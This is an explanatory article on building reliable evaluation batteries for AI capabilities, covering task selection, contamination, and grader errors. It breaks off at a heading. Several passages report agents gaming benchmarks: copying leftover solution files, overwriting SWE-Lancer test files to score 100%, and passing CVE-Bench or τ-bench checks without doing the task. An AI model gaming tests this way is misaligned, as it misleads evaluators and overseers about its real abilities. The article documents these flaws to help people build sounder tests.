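# How to design reliable test batteries for AI capabilities

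## What is an evaluation battery, and what makes one good?

An evaluation battery is a set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, that measures one or more abilities of an AI system. The tasks may be multiple-choice biology questions, math problems with a single numerical answer, or software bugs to fix. A published battery is usually called a benchmark. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between products.

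Designers build a battery to measure a target ability, such as skill at repairing software. Psychologists would call this ability the construct. Evaluators cannot observe it directly and can only count successes on particular tasks under particular conditions. Much of the design work is making that count reflect the target ability closely.

The word "battery" comes from psychological testing. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published thirty short tests for French children, arranged by difficulty, because they did not think any single test could measure intelligence. Machine learning adopted the format late, and its early benchmarks mostly tested one skill each. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two of them. On a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, the leading AI methods could not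 beat simple statistical ones. On ImageNet, a test of image classification, a neural network's success in 2012 set off the current wave of research. In 2018 Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE, which combined nine English-language tasks in one average score. Within about a year the best systems had passed its human baseline and GLUE was saturated, meaning that their scores were too high for it to separate them. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects. In 2022 about 450 contributors assembled more than 200 tasks in BIG-bench, and a Stanford group released HELM, which tested many models under the same conditions and reported robustness, calibration and efficiency as well as accuracy.

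### One task, from instruction to score

Suppose a team wants to measure how well AI systems repair small programs. The team takes 40 programs and plants five faults in each, which gives 200 tasks in 40 groups of five similar tasks. Each task costs $200 to write and check, so the battery costs $40,000 to build. A run, meaning one attempt by one system at one task, costs $4, so a single pass through the battery costs $800. An automatic grader decides whether each attempt succeeded. One model attempts every task once and passes 120. These fictional figures stay the same wherever this example reappears.

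One of the tasks concerns an invoicing program. The instruction is to find and fix a fault that makes totals wrong when an order includes a refund. The environment is a copy of the program on an isolated machine, where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside. Because a language model only produces text, software called the scaffold passes its commands to the machine, returns the output, keeps a record of earlier steps and ends the run when the budget runs out. After the model submits a repaired program, the grader, a set of tests the model has not seen, runs it on sample invoices. The scoring rule then turns the result into a number, here one point if every test passes and zero otherwise. The reported score, 60%, is the average over all 200 tasks.

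A model's score depends on the scoring rule. If the team allowed five attempts at each task and awarded the point for any success, the score would probably rise, and it would reflect what the model can do with luck and repeated tries more than what it does on a typical attempt.

A problem in any part of this chain can make the score misrepresent the ability. The instruction may omit that some refunds are partial, so that a sensible repair fails. The environment may lack a software library. The tests may accept a wrong repair (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false fail). A task is faulty if its wording, reference answer, environment or tests make its result misleading. Scores can also mislead for reasons outside the task's text. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes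 from nine countries and the European Union, warns evaluators that a model can find and copy solution files left in the testing environment, and that providers may serve a degraded version of a model. A model may also fail because the evaluator gave it a poor prompt or too small a budget. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and budgets so that a model shows the ability it has.

The 60% can also be read as an estimate of either benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected performance on these 200 tasks. Generalised accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of tasks that the 200 are treated as sampling, here small program repairs in general. If the tasks were independent draws from that population, the standard error of the score would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from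 roughly 53% to 67%. But five faults in one program resemble one another, and a model that cannot follow the program may well fail all five, so the real uncertainty about generalised accuracy is probably larger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3 addresses this kind of statistical problem.

### What a wrong score costs

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. Many only want to compare systems. A firm choosing between two models for its programmers needs to know which is better, but not exactly how good either one is. A broken task that no system can pass lowers both scores by half a point without changing their order. The harmful errors are those that favour one model, such as a prompt format that works well with one developer's models but poorly with another's. If the firm buys the worse model as a result, it loses some money and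 time but can usually switch.

Others use batteries to track progress. During training, developers compare versions of a model that differ in one respect and test intermediate copies for signs of decline. Hugging Face's guide *What is model evaluation about?* recommends tasks that are cheap and quick to run and give a signal stronger than the noise. A noisy score can lead a team to keep a change that did nothing or drop one that helped, and then repeat the mistake in a much more expensive training run. Outside observers track the whole field over years. A constant error does little harm to their comparisons, but an error that grows or shrinks over time produces a false trend. Contamination, a model's exposure to the tasks or answers before the test, can look like a gain in ability, and saturation, when scores are near the maximum, can make progress seem to have stopped.

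A developer may commit to adding safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, and use a battery to decide whether it can. An error that affects all systems equally does not change a ranking, but it can put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold on the example battery were 65%. The model's score of 60% is below it, but the interval reaches 67%, so the evaluator cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. A score that is too low may lead the developer to release a dangerous system without safeguards, which is harder to undo than the needless delay and expense caused by a score that is too high. The International Network advises evaluators to choose statistics that suit the purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk assessment. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires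 developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and internally valid, and that the results hold outside the test conditions.

### Three demands, and how they conflict

An evaluation battery is useful only if its tasks measure the target ability. It should also be affordable, and people should be able to check and improve it.

Precision per dollar is a better measure of affordability than total price. A practical test is to calculate the cost of halving the standard error, which requires four times as many tasks if we assume for simplicity that tasks are independent. The example team would have to write 600 new tasks for $120,000 and spend another $2,400 to run one model on them, which would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to 1.7. Whether that is worth the money depends on the decision. If the firm choosing between two models would choose the same one with either battery,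 the smaller battery is the better value.

A result is checkable if an outsider can verify it without relying on the evaluator's word. For any of the 120 passes, the outsider should be able to establish what the model did and why the grader accepted it, which requires good records. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, as well as the logs of any language model that acts as a judge. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact state of the code and all settings. Repeating the run can't replace these records because outputs vary between runs even at "temperature zero", the setting that removes deliberate randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests.

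Improvability means that people can find and fix errors without making old scores useless. Suppose a user discovers, a year after release, that one of the hidden tests for the invoicing task is wrong. If the team kept the repaired programs that last year's models submitted, it can correct the test and regrade those programs at almost no cost to learn what the models would have scored. But if the instruction has to change, the old submissions are attempts at a different problem. The team must then pay $4 for each new run, which is possible only if the developer still offers the old model.

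A design that does well on one of these demands often does worse on another. Secrecy is the clearest example. Anyone can inspect published tasks, but those tasks also end up in training data, so several recent projects have kept theirs private. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the programme that NIST announced in July 2026 tests models on sequestered data so that no developer can train on it, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety. Scale AI took a similar approach with DualChem, a battery of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that a trustworthy result needed questions no model had seen.

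Scale reports that the models it tested answer about half of the DualChem questions correctly, and the best of them about 67%. Because the questions are held out, a reader who doubts the 67% cannot check whether the reference answers are right. In the NIST programme, a public body holds the data and applies the same metrics to every model, which gives readers more reason to trust the results but still no way to check them. NIST lists as an open question how the public release of benchmarks helps or constrains later testing. A partial remedy is to publish a sample and let outside auditors inspect the rest. The example team might release four of its 40 programs with all their faults. Releasing one fault from each program would be unwise, since a model trained on that fault would have an advantage on the program's other four faults.

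Cost also limits checking. Paying an expert to spend half an hour reading the log of a $4 run costs more than the run, so people will read only a small share of the logs. Automatic grading makes large batteries possible, but the International Network warns that it can lead evaluators to test abilities that are easy for a machine to score instead of those they care about. The Network recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample, which also costs money.

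Saving work when writing tasks can also make repairs harder. Writing one program with five faults takes less work than writing five programs with one fault each, but a mistake in the shared program can spoil all five tasks, which are worth 2.5 points of the score. Repairs also make scores harder to compare over time, because correcting ten flawed tasks can move the score by as much as five points with no change in the model.

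### Official guidance

Official guidance covers running a battery more fully than building one. On 30 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for public comment. According to the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. Its three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary. NIST calls them preliminary and asked commenters which were already established and which were only emerging.

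The draft covers only automated benchmarks and deals mainly with measuring capabilities. CAISI acknowledged that such evaluations cannot meet every objective and said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

The International Network's document appeared in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), describes it as the network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance builds on the NIST draft and is intended for third-party evaluators, who often have little money. It covers only existing automated evaluations, and expressly leaves out how to build new ones and how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, expert assessment of professional-level work, open-world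 evaluations, studies of a model's propensity to behave in certain ways, and studies of human uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. Agents, systems that use tools and take many steps on their own, are also outside its scope, though the network thinks that many of its practices apply to them and refers readers to the NIST draft for more. The example battery would fall outside the document's scope both because the team is building it and because the model acts as an agent in it.

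Even within that scope, some of the advice is hard to follow on a small budget. The network suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks and compute the final score on the remaining 20–30%. Keeping the two sets separate makes sense, because tuning a prompt to particular tasks inflates the model's score on them. But on the example battery, this split would leave only 40 to 60 tasks for the final score, giving a standard error of six to eight points even if the tasks were independent. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. It leaves open which practices an evaluator with limited resources should put first, and whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power counts as good practice.

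NIST has started on some of the omitted subjects. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft of NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations that want to build evaluations around their own objectives. NIST took comments on that draft from 7 August to 6 October (NIST, 2026). On 24 November it released a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

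## Which tasks belong in a battery?

A team can only choose tasks well if it knows which decision the score will inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for safety evaluations in which the evaluator first establishes who will use the result and for what. The evaluator then describes who might cause harm and how. Next, the evaluator identifies which abilities would make a critical difference to such a person, and at what level each becomes dangerous.

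Their example is an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned about people who work at the site. These employees can program and know the place, so the official would learn little from tests of general programming or outside reconnaissance. They would need more help with moving unnoticed between machines inside the network, so the tasks should test that. The suggested threshold is code that moves through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. Experts should agree on the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute does more harm once the results are in.

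The same order works for more routine decisions. Suppose the example battery is meant to help a firm choose between two models for its programmers. The team might define the target ability as fixing a bug in a small program that someone else wrote, given a description of the symptom, without breaking anything that worked before. It should also state what the definition leaves out, such as designing new features or asking the customer what they meant.

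The next step is to list the parts of the ability. The team might choose eight kinds of fault, including errors in dates, money and file handling, and write 25 tasks for each. But if a third of the firm's recorded bugs involve dates, equal numbers would misrepresent its work, and the team should write more date tasks or give them more weight. With only 25 tasks of each kind, a score of 60% has a standard error of almost ten points even if the tasks are independent, so the scores for single kinds of fault will be rough.

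Some overlap between tasks is useful because most tasks rest on assumptions about how a model will approach them, according to Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*. A capable model may therefore fail a task for an odd reason, and a weak model may pass one by luck. Useful overlap would be, for example, testing for the same kind of fault in several programs rather than for several faults in one program.

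### How benchmark builders choose tasks in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well published benchmarks are designed to measure what they are meant to measure. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a small language model cut these to 522, and human reviewers kept 445. A team of 29 experts then coded each benchmark on 21 items, covering how the paper defined the ability, where the tasks came from, how answers were scored and what evidence the paper gave for its claims. Two reviewers separately coded 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (mean kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the review's percentages are approximate.

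About 22% of the papers did not define the ability they set out to measure. Of those that did, nearly half used a contested definition. In 12.3% of cases, all the tasks came from data that happened to be readily available, and in another 27.0%, some of them did. Reusing such data can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of their validity.

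Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Builders should define the ability and measure its parts separately, keep unrelated skills from affecting the result, sample tasks that represent the whole ability, and report the limitations of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and state why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review, or anything after 2024, so current practice may be better or worse than the review found.

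A clear definition does not guarantee that the tasks match it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysing the 48 that remained after they dropped those with saturated scores or formatting problems. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, although they should agree more if reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different abilities. The two abilities could still be distinct, because some models are better at nearly everything and the analysis does not remove that effect. But a builder needs more than the labels to justify reporting separate scores for reasoning and knowledge.

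The same method can show that an individual benchmark measures something other than what it was designed to measure. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like a reasoning benchmark does. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues suggest that builders run a new benchmark on some of the models in their public dataset and check how the results correlate with the existing scores. At $800 a model, testing ten models would cost the example team $8,000, a fifth of what it spent on writing the tasks.

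### Where the tasks come from

Builders can take tasks from records of real work, pay experts to write them, or have a language model generate them. Many combine sources. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a single one.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Leakage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of real work | High | Low to collect, higher to clean up | High if the records are public | Often poor, because the original readers knew the context |
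| Experts | Depends on the writer's experience | High | Low while the tasks stay private | Good, if someone else has tried the task |
| Language models | Uncertain | Low to write, but experts must check the result | Tasks may resemble training data | Fluent, but sometimes wrong |

Designers who take tasks from records of real work don't have to guess what the work involves. However, a real bug report might read only "totals wrong again, see Tuesday's call". The person who wrote the report didn't intend it as a test, and the programmer who fixed the bug didn't write the accompanying checks for that purpose either. This is one reason audits of SWE-bench, a battery built from bug reports in public software projects, have found tests that accept wrong repairs.

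The best guide to the price of expert-written tasks is a bounty scheme run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR marked the scheme as out of date in March 2024. It paid $200 for a detailed specification. For a working, tested task, it paid three times what it would cost to have a person do the task, so the bounty was $3,000 if the task took ten hours for an engineer earning $100 an hour. A bonus for covering an important ability, or for being unlikely to be in training data, could raise this to $4,500. At the base price, the example team's $40,000 would have bought 13 such tasks. The team's own tasks cost $200 each because they are short and five of them share a program.

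METR's criteria for tasks are less outdated than its prices. It wanted each task's difficulty to stay constant, so it preferred a local copy of the documentation to the live internet, where someone might post a solution. It also wanted agents to get stuck for different reasons on different tasks, because if every task required web browsing, a small improvement in browsing would look like a sudden jump in general ability. It preferred mundane difficulties, such as incompatible software and missing information, to a single clever puzzle. Someone other than the task's author had to attempt each task from the instructions alone and keep a log of progress, and METR expected this checking to be a substantial part of the total work.

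Checking matters at least as much for tasks written by a language model, which appeared in 31.2% of the reviewed benchmarks. Bean and colleagues warn that adding synthetic tasks can make a battery larger but less representative. For example, a model asked to invent bugs will probably produce the kinds that people write about most. An expert still has to confirm that each task is clear and possible, so using a model saves less than the price of generating text suggests.

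### How hard the tasks should be

A task that both models always pass, or always fail, doesn't help the firm choose between them. To track progress over years, a battery needs a fairly even spread of difficulty, which METR also asked for. If half of the 200 tasks took a person five minutes and the other half a full day, the scores of steadily improving models would rise quickly to 50%, stay there for a long time and then rise again. An observer might mistake the pause for a real slowdown. For a decision about a safety threshold, it makes sense to put more tasks near the threshold, with some below it to show how quickly models are approaching it.

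Builders need a measure of difficulty to do this, and the obvious one is how long a person takes. But human times are expensive to collect and can be misleading. Gekker and colleagues give the example of security competitions, where people often measure a puzzle's difficulty by the time until the first team solves it. Some cryptography puzzles take hours only because a computer has to try a huge number of keys, even though the team sees the solution at once.

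*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing each task by what it demands. Its battery, ADeLe (for annotated demand levels), uses 18 scales, most of which cover a kind of thinking or knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science. Each scale runs from 0, meaning that the task makes no such demand, to 5 and above, with three example tasks for every level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these, its ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with the consensus of five people, where 1 is perfect.

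These ratings let researchers define an ability without using an average score. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions that rate no higher on any other scale, plot a model's success rate against the demand level and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If someone added copies of the hardest questions to the set, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

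In the example battery, the invoicing task might rate 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for applied science, which includes business. Rating all 200 tasks might show that the hardest ones are hard mainly because they require accounting knowledge, which the team didn't mean to test. Two other measures capture difficulty that has little to do with ability. Volume reflects how long a task takes. Getting ten additions all right is harder than getting one right, but requires no better arithmetic. Unguessability is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

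When Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to existing benchmarks, they found that many tested unintended abilities or covered too narrow a range of the intended ones. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required several kinds of knowledge. In a 2026 essay urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with what they actually measure. The best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%. The team doesn't define these percentages, but they are consistent with the share of all listed abilities that were both claimed and measured. Tasks in a benchmark that scored 0% may still use the claimed ability, but at too few levels to count.

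Better evidence for the scales is that they help predict results. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, from the ratings alone, which questions a language model would get right. Given one question the language model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 81% for kinds of task left out of its training data and to 75% for entire benchmarks left out. The first version of ADeLe, from March 2025, covers only text, and the strongest models of that time already answered many of its hardest questions correctly. A team building a battery for current agents would have to add higher levels, and probably new scales.

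### Tasks that measure something else

After drafting the tasks, the team must remove any that a model can pass without the target ability or fail despite having it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this requirement task validity and treats it separately from outcome validity, which is whether the grader recognises success.

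No task fully meets this standard, since even the invoicing task requires a model to read English. Realistically, every tested model should have any other abilities a task requires, or the team should measure those abilities separately. For example, if answers must follow a strict format, the team can first test whether each model can produce that format.

Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service for an airline and a shop, gives credit on some tasks to agents that do nothing. In these tasks, customers make requests that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database is unchanged, which is also true if the agent does nothing. These impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, so an agent that returns empty responses scores 38% on the airline tasks.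 An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, so it must have failed some of the impossible requests by changing the database when it shouldn't have.

These tasks are worth fixing rather than deleting, because knowing when to refuse is part of the job. The builders could require the agent to give the correct reason for refusing. Or they could pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow, and award the point only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that did nothing would then score zero. Zhu and colleagues use the case to illustrate task validity but also list it among the failures of grading, which is reasonable because changing either the task or the grader would fix it.

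The Agentic Benchmark Checklist contains ten checks for task validity. Several concern the environment. Builders should state software versions, make sure outside services stay available, clear out leftovers from earlier tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment at release. Others concern the task itself, such as verifying the reference answer, writing an automatic solver to show that the task is possible, and investigating odd results in a pilot. Seven of ten popular benchmarks had problems with task validity. In SWE-Lancer, a battery of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. OSWorld, which tests computer use, relied on live websites, and changes to them had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, lowering one agent's score on the browser section by 28 percentage points.

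The example team can run two of these checks with little effort. It can submit every program unchanged, which should score zero, and the original code from before anyone planted the faults, which should pass all 200 tasks. Any task that gives a different result needs attention. These checks won't find every shortcut, so the team should also read some of the successful attempts.

### Contamination

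A sound task can become invalid if a model has already seen the answer. Gekker and colleagues describe a security exercise in which a model had to extract a hidden piece of text from a file. Without running anything, the model wrote a command and the output it expected, including the correct hidden text. It then submitted the text and passed.

Contamination is often less obvious than this, since a model may remember part of an answer or a closely related problem. Bean and colleagues add that a field can overfit to a popular benchmark as researchers keep the methods that raise scores on it, even if no developer trains on the tasks. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, than on the originals.

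The most direct defence is to keep the tasks private, but then outsiders can't check them, as with the DualChem questions. Keeping tasks private also takes continual effort. METR told contributors to keep tasks off the public web and to turn off chat history in any AI tools they used while writing them. Testing a model hosted by its developer also sends the tasks to that developer, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to train on them.

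Fresh tasks provide protection for a while, but someone has to keep writing them. If the example team replaced ten of its 40 programs every year, the 50 new tasks would cost $10,000 a year, and scores from different years would be harder to compare. Changing the details of old tasks is cheaper, but a model may still recognize them. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a new version is different enough if it is harder to connect to the old one than to solve, but they admit that this is difficult to establish in practice.

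A held-out split, in which the team publishes only some of the tasks, can reveal contamination, because a model that does much better on the public tasks has probably seen them. Suppose the team published 30 programs and held back 10, giving 150 public tasks and 50 private ones. With scores of around 60%, the difference between the public and private scores would have a standard error of about eight points, even if the tasks were independent. The team would need a gap of about 16 points to be confident that it wasn't due to chance. A split of this size can therefore detect severe contamination, but would often miss a model that had memorised a tenth of the public tasks.

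Builders can also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every published file so that developers can filter the files out of their training data. This takes almost no effort but only works if developers do filter. Cutting off internet access during the test stops a model from looking up the answer but makes the test less realistic, since programmers and attackers can search the web.

### Does automatic grading decide what gets measured?

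All this advice assumes that the team picks an ability first and then finds a way to grade it. Some evidence supports the International Network's warning that automatic grading can reverse this order. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching against a reference answer for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Zhou and colleagues found few questions that made high demands on verbal expression or on understanding other people's minds. The example battery has the same bias, because it rewards repairs that pass the tests whether or not another programmer could understand them.

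The way a benchmark is graded may also influence its results more than the ability it tests. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, and found that sharing a score format predicted similar model rankings better than testing the same ability did. The clearest divide was between benchmarks that use a language model as a judge and all the others. So although replacing exact matching with a model judge would let a team test more abilities, it might introduce a new bias.

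Tasks in a battery don't have to be graded automatically. METR preferred a robust rubric for human graders to an unreliable automatic score, and suggested ways to keep the human work short. The agent should produce something a grader can assess without reading the whole run, and software can collect the relevant material in advance. For a task to build a playable board game, METR proposed requiring that the program be able to start from any position, so a grader could go straight to the unusual cases.

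A few such tasks are affordable. If the example team added 20 repairs that an engineer graded for readability, at 15 minutes each and $100 an hour, the grading would add $500 to the $800 cost of testing a model. That is a large increase, and 20 tasks would reveal only big differences between models. If the team leaves these tasks out, it should describe its result as the share of repairs that pass the tests, not as a measure of overall skill in software repair.

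## How can an answer be checked, and how often is the check wrong?

A battery has outcome validity if its grader accepts every correct attempt and rejects every incorrect one. Zhu and colleagues found that seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined had flaws in outcome validity. The size and direction of the errors depend heavily on the kind of grader.

Error rates are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose 12 of the 120 passes in the example battery were wrong repairs, and all 80 failures were marked correctly. The false passes would be 10% of the passes, 6% of all attempts and 13% of the 92 attempts that should have failed. A reader who sees only "10% wrong" can't tell how much correcting the errors would change the score.

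### Matching an exact answer

The simplest grader compares the model's final answer with a stored reference answer. Software extracts the answer from the model's text, perhaps by looking for whatever follows the word "Answer", and checks whether it matches the reference exactly. Alternatively, it checks whether the model's text contains the reference. This takes almost no computation, and anyone who repeats it gets the same grade.

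Most errors from comparing whole strings are false fails, where a correct answer is marked wrong. If the reference is 1/2, a crude matcher rejects 0.5, and a model that omits the expected word "Answer" may get no credit. Earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues found that unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Builders can avoid many of these errors by accepting equivalent answers and stating the required format in the task. If a model then doesn't follow the format, it is fair to count that as a failure.

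Searching for the reference inside a longer response accepts some of these answers, but it also accepts wrong ones. The response "not Paris" contains "Paris", and a model can pass by listing every possible answer. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its shop tasks, the reference is text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, used a matcher that ignored irrelevant extra text. It also used a language model to grade tasks whose right answer was "N/A", and that model accepted an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's grading overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

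Matching also requires a task with one short, definite answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They found 115 problems that asked for a proof, for which the reference might be just "Yes, proven", and 54 that asked for an estimate. On one of the estimation problems, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the problem's own scoring rule, but the benchmark's grader marked it wrong because it differed from the exact value.

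### Running tests on a program

For software, the grader can run the model's program to test it. Each SWE-bench task has some tests that the faulty program fails, which check the repair, and others that it already passes, which check that the repair breaks nothing else. Running the tests takes a little computer time, but most of the effort goes into writing tests that cover the important cases.

A wrong repair can pass a weak test. One SWE-bench task requires fixing a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, so that it handles missing values in two lists, x and y. The original test had missing values in both lists. One agent's repair removed them from each list separately and reported an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the test, but it fails if only one list has a missing value.

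In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps systematically. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, at an average cost of $1.60 a task, and ran them on both the original human repair and the agents' repairs that SWE-bench had accepted. Where an agent's repair gave different results from the human one, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were too weak. They did this for two subsets of the benchmark, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that professional developers had already checked for problems). The original tests were insufficient in 23 Lite tasks (7.7%) and 26 Verified tasks (5.2%). On those 26 Verified tasks, 92 of the 584 accepted repairs were wrong.

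The software that read the test logs also sometimes mistook a comment for the name of a test when a log entry ran over two lines. Fixing this error exposed 64 wrong repairs in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. Altogether, Yu and colleagues found 176 false passes in Lite and 169 in Verified. Removing them changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of the 45 on Verified (24.4%).

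The effect on scores was smaller than these shares suggest. On Verified, the 45 agents had 169 false passes in total, which is fewer than four each on average, or less than one percentage point. Many ranks changed because the agents' scores were so close. The top two agents scored 55.0% and 54.2% before the correction, and both scored 53.6% after it. Weak tests could therefore mislead a firm choosing between the two, but they barely affect an estimate of how good either one is. The true number of false passes is probably higher, because the method can examine only tasks that at least one agent has passed, and the new tests can have gaps too.

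The effect can be much larger when a single weakness affects every task. KernelBench tests whether models can write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. It compares each kernel's outputs with those of a correct program on random inputs, a method called fuzz testing. The numbers in the inputs varied, but the shape of the data and its layout in memory did not, so a kernel that worked for only one arrangement could pass. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined the kernels from an earlier project, they found KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. Even varied inputs may miss errors if they don't affect the output. ReLU, a common function in neural networks, returns zero for every negative number, so a program that always returns zero would pass a test that used only negative inputs.

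Good tests still leave out things that programmers care about. For SWE-bench Verified, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three software projects whether they would accept 296 repairs by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing. The adjusted rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

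The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human repairs. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Working backwards from METR's averages, the gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The reviews also differed from normal practice, because the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks and the models couldn't revise their work in response to comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

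Some of the rejected repairs left the bug in place or broke other code, so they were false passes by any standard. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests graded these correctly if the target ability is fixing the bug, but not if it is producing work that a project would use. METR also checked 27 issues for false fails and found one (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid repair. Since developers had already screened these tasks for tests that reject valid repairs, other batteries may have a higher rate of false fails.

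### Comparing the final state

Many agent tasks change something outside the conversation, such as a booking in a database. A state grader compares the state of the environment after the run with the state a successful run should produce. Like a program test, it takes little compute to run, and most of the work is deciding what to compare.

False passes occur when the state a grader checks for can arise without the agent completing the task, as with the τ-bench agents that passed by doing nothing. This also happened in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent uses a web form to send the site's database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is true. The agent can then extract information one guess at a time by measuring the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but a command can appear there without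 taking effect, so agents could pass by putting it anywhere in their request. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated success by 32.5 percentage points.

CVE-Bench had another fault, which was discovered because agents always passed one type of task. The task was to make a website contact a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. Blocking that route lowered success rates by 10%. Both faults were found while CVE-Bench was still in development, when they were easy to fix.

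False fails occur when the test's builders overlook a legitimate result. If a customer asks for any morning flight and the reference state contains only the 8:15, an agent that books the 9:30 fails unfairly. Zhu and colleagues recommend listing every state that success could produce. They also recommend checking parts of the environment that the task should not affect, because an agent that books the right flight but deletes another passenger's booking should fail.

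### Checking a formal proof

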